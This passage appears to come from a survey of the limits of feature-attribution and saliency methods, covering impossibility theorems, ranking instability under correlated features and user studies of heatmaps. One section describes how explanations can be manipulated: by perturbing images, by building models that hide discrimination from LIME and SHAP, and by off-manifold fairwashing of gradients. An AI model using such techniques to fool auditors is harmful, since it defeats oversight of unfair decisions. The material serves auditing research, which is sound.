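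Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such cases exist for every input, under these conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.
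- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value.
- At least some of the baseline data lie outside the range of changes we are asking about.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are.

Suppose we want to tell models with one behaviour, such as rising, from models with another, such as falling, using only the score. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rates at which our rule correctly identifies each kind of model, taking the worst case over all models of that kind. Then

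sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A coin flip also reaches 1, because it is right half the time about each kind.

The proof generalises the example. For any behaviour near the input and any target score, we can build a model that depends on one feature and has that behaviour and score. By linearity and completeness, the feature's score is the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline data. We can therefore raise or lower the function at the baseline data until the score equals the target, without changing it near the input. Doing this for a rising and a falling function gives two models with the same score. A rule that answers "rising" with probability p for that score is right about the rising model with probability p and about the falling one with probability 1 − p.

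### From worst cases to trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider randomly drawn models of simple forms, such as ax² − x, where a follows a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with baseline data spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the score is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. They have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

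They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried to infer from the scores whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. The changes covered up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. On the five tabular datasets, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

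On the three image datasets, every method performed close to chance. This is weaker evidence against heatmaps, because each test concerned a single pixel, while people usually read a heatmap by region.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and querying the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would help, we can enter one and run the network. Testing a few random values is often enough for a single feature. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 per unit of the feature, and we want to know whether an increase of up to 0.05 can change it by 0.01 or more. If it can, the output differs from its original value over at least a fifth of that range, so testing 11 random values from the range will detect a difference with a probability of over 90%. If the output never changes, none of the tests will show a difference.

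Querying takes many more evaluations when features may matter only in combination. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that the same reliability would take about 20,000 evaluations, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features.

The scores are still correct for what they are defined to measure. A score of 1 for g correctly means that g's output is 1 higher than at the baseline. For a linear model, dividing each feature's score by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the exact slope. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove can answer questions about sufficiently small changes, or to verified sufficient sets, which aren't scores. It also doesn't formally apply to occlusion, which isn't complete, but occlusion gives f and g the same score, so it fails on the same pair.

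Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. The condition about continuous features doesn't hold here, because a trial either applies a rule or drops it. The inference is still unsafe, because a rule may help in some combinations of rules and hurt in others, and these effects can average to zero.

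### Correlated features and retrained networks

People also use scores to learn which features matter for a task in general, beyond one network. Correlated features make this difficult. Suppose x2 always equals x1 in the training data. The two-input network then has the same output on that data as two other networks, each of which reads only one input. The integrated gradients scores at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), are:

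| Network | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x1) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x2) | 0 | 1 |

The data give no reason to prefer one of these networks, so the random starting weights may decide which one training produces. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

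- **Faithful:** it places one feature above another whenever the model's own scores do.
- **Stable:** it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- **Complete:** it decides every pair, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of attribution scores.

The proof's main assumption is that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first ranks higher and another in which the second does. A complete ranking must put one of the two, say x1, above the other, x2. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for every model, so it isn't faithful to a model in which x2 ranks higher. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

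The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption, so in practice it matters how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues ranked features by their average absolute SHAP values over a dataset. They trained 50 boosted-tree models on breast cancer data, where two measures of tumour size, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98. The order of these two features differed in 48% of comparisons between models.

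With 20 neural networks on the same data, 87% of feature pairs changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. Rerunning Kernel SHAP on a single network produced that much disagreement for only 11% of pairs, so sampling error explains little of the instability. Differences in test data may explain more, since using the same test data throughout reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23% for the boosted trees.

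Correlation alone isn't enough to make a ranking unstable. In one set of loan records, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but their order never changed, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. If Δ is the average gap between two features' importance and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models, the probability that a model reverses the usual order is roughly

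Φ(−Δ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap equal to one standard deviation gives about 16%.

The proposed remedy, DASH, trains many models independently and averages each feature's importance. Averaging over M models divides σ by √M, and truly interchangeable features end up tied, so the ranking is no longer complete. On simulated data, 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%. For tumour perimeter and area, the reversal rate was still about 30% with 25 models, and reaching 5% would take an estimated 120 models, based on the formula.

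DASH estimates what networks trained in this way tend to rely on, so it doesn't explain the output of one particular network. It suits a scientist studying tumours. Someone debugging a deployed network should use that network's own scores, because the network is fixed and the ranking doesn't need to stay the same after retraining.

In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues with 25 models and correlated income features, 43% of refused applicants would have received a different main reason for the refusal depending on which model the lender used.

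### Explanations built to mislead

Someone who controls the input or the model can deliberately make an explanation misleading. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images in ways a person could hardly see. The network's output stayed almost constant, but the saliency map changed into a picture they had chosen, in one case a line of text saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

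Sarpong and Commey trace the instability of attribution maps to sudden jumps in a ReLU network's slopes. A small change in the input can trigger these jumps while barely changing the output. Dombrowski and colleagues derive a limit on how much the maps can change and use it to propose more robust ones.

Changing the model is a greater concern for audits. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminate on real records but behave harmlessly on the off-distribution inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so the explanations look harmless too. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeated the attack in ten experiments and reports that in nine of them, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 5% of explanations. An alternative explanation method that the paper introduces resisted the attack.

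Gradients have a similar weakness. Real data usually fill only a thin region of the space of possible inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that one can choose a model's slopes in directions leading out of that region without changing its outputs inside it.

Existing defences are incomplete. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists sampling closer to the real data and training that penalises models whose explanations are easily manipulated. AXE, a quality measure from *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), uses nearest-neighbour models to check whether an explanation's top features separate the model's classes. When *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicated the attack by Slack and colleagues, AXE always scored the correct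 explanation above the manipulated ones. However, that test included the correct explanation among the candidates, and an auditor may not have it.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that detection can't eliminate cherry-picking in general. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, cites a proof that a model's owner can mislead an auditor who sees the model's predictions but relies on post hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. An auditor with real records should therefore also compare the model's decisions across groups, which requires no explanation method.

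### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

An explanation has to help its reader as well as be faithful to the network. People often hope that saliency maps will reveal spurious features, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray that happens to predict the diagnosis. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training networks to rely on a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding its spurious signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class linked to that signal.

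The maps could highlight the tag when the images contained it. On hand X-rays, their structural similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81. But the similarity was still between 0.46 and 0.61 for sound networks, which ignored the tag, so a user could easily suspect a sound network of relying on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. A map also can't highlight a tag on an image that has none, so a user who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at images that contain it.

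Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that there might be spurious signals. The table gives median ratings. TCAV, a method included for comparison, measures how much a network relies on a concept that the user names.

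| Explanation | Sound network, not warned | Sound network, warned | Faulty network, not warned | Faulty network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

No unwarned group rejected the faulty network, so Adebayo and colleagues call the methods ineffective. That seems slightly harsh on SmoothGrad, because people who saw its maps doubted the faulty network enough to rate it a point lower than people who saw no explanation did. Warned participants rejected the network only when they were given TCAV explanations.

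*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and concludes that some explanations may detect unknown spurious signals. Both studies compare explanations of faulty networks with explanations of sound ones, but someone checking a single network may have no sound network to compare it with.

### Predicting what the network will do

If an explanation helps people understand a network, they should be able to predict its output on new inputs. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's labels and heatmaps, then predicted its labels for seven new images without heatmaps. One control group saw no heatmaps. Another saw maps of visually conspicuous regions, which don't depend on the network, in case any heatmap would make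 people pay more attention.

The first task used a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, a shortcut that Ribeiro and colleagues had used to demonstrate LIME. The second used leaves from two plant families that beginners find hard to tell apart. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the network had mislabelled. The table gives the accuracy of people's predictions in the last round.

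| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Conspicuous regions | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Grad-CAM clearly helped people discover a background shortcut that nobody had told them about. This is the best evidence here that heatmaps can expose a fault, but the conditions were favourable because every photograph had a background and half the examples showed the network making a mistake. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave smaller but still significant gains on the leaves, and no method helped on the foxes.

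Methods with better deletion scores weren't more useful to people, and some of the best-scoring methods were among the least useful. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which regions a network uses but not what it responds to in those regions. Learning that a network uses a fox's ears doesn't help people tell apart two species with similar ears. In their data, the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. That pattern comes from only three tasks, which also differ in other ways.

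### Trusting a wrong prediction

A heatmap may also make a wrong prediction more convincing. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM and three other methods in 19 studies with 50 people each. Shown a bird photograph with a prediction and a Grad-CAM map, participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so the maps did little to help them spot mistakes. No group judged the predictions without explanations, so the study doesn't show how much of this trust came from the maps.

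In a harder test, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible labels, with the label names hidden, and chose the one they thought was correct. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Photographs | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| ImageNet objects | 51.2% | 30.0% |

The maps helped people recognise the correct label mainly when the network had already found it. People were better at guessing which label the network had chosen, and did so correctly 53.6% of the time on birds the network got wrong. This suggests that the maps carry some information about the network even when they don't help people correct it. Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

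More recent studies haven't settled the question. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification, but the ratings don't measure whether the students understood the network. Furby et al. (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave some participants saliency maps, but always together with other explanations, so the study can't show the effect of the maps alone.

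*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether adding material such as accuracy statistics to an explanation could persuade people that a biased model was fair. As its title states, the added material led people to support the model without justification. Higher trust is therefore a poor measure of an explanation's success, unless people also trust the model less when it is wrong or unfair.
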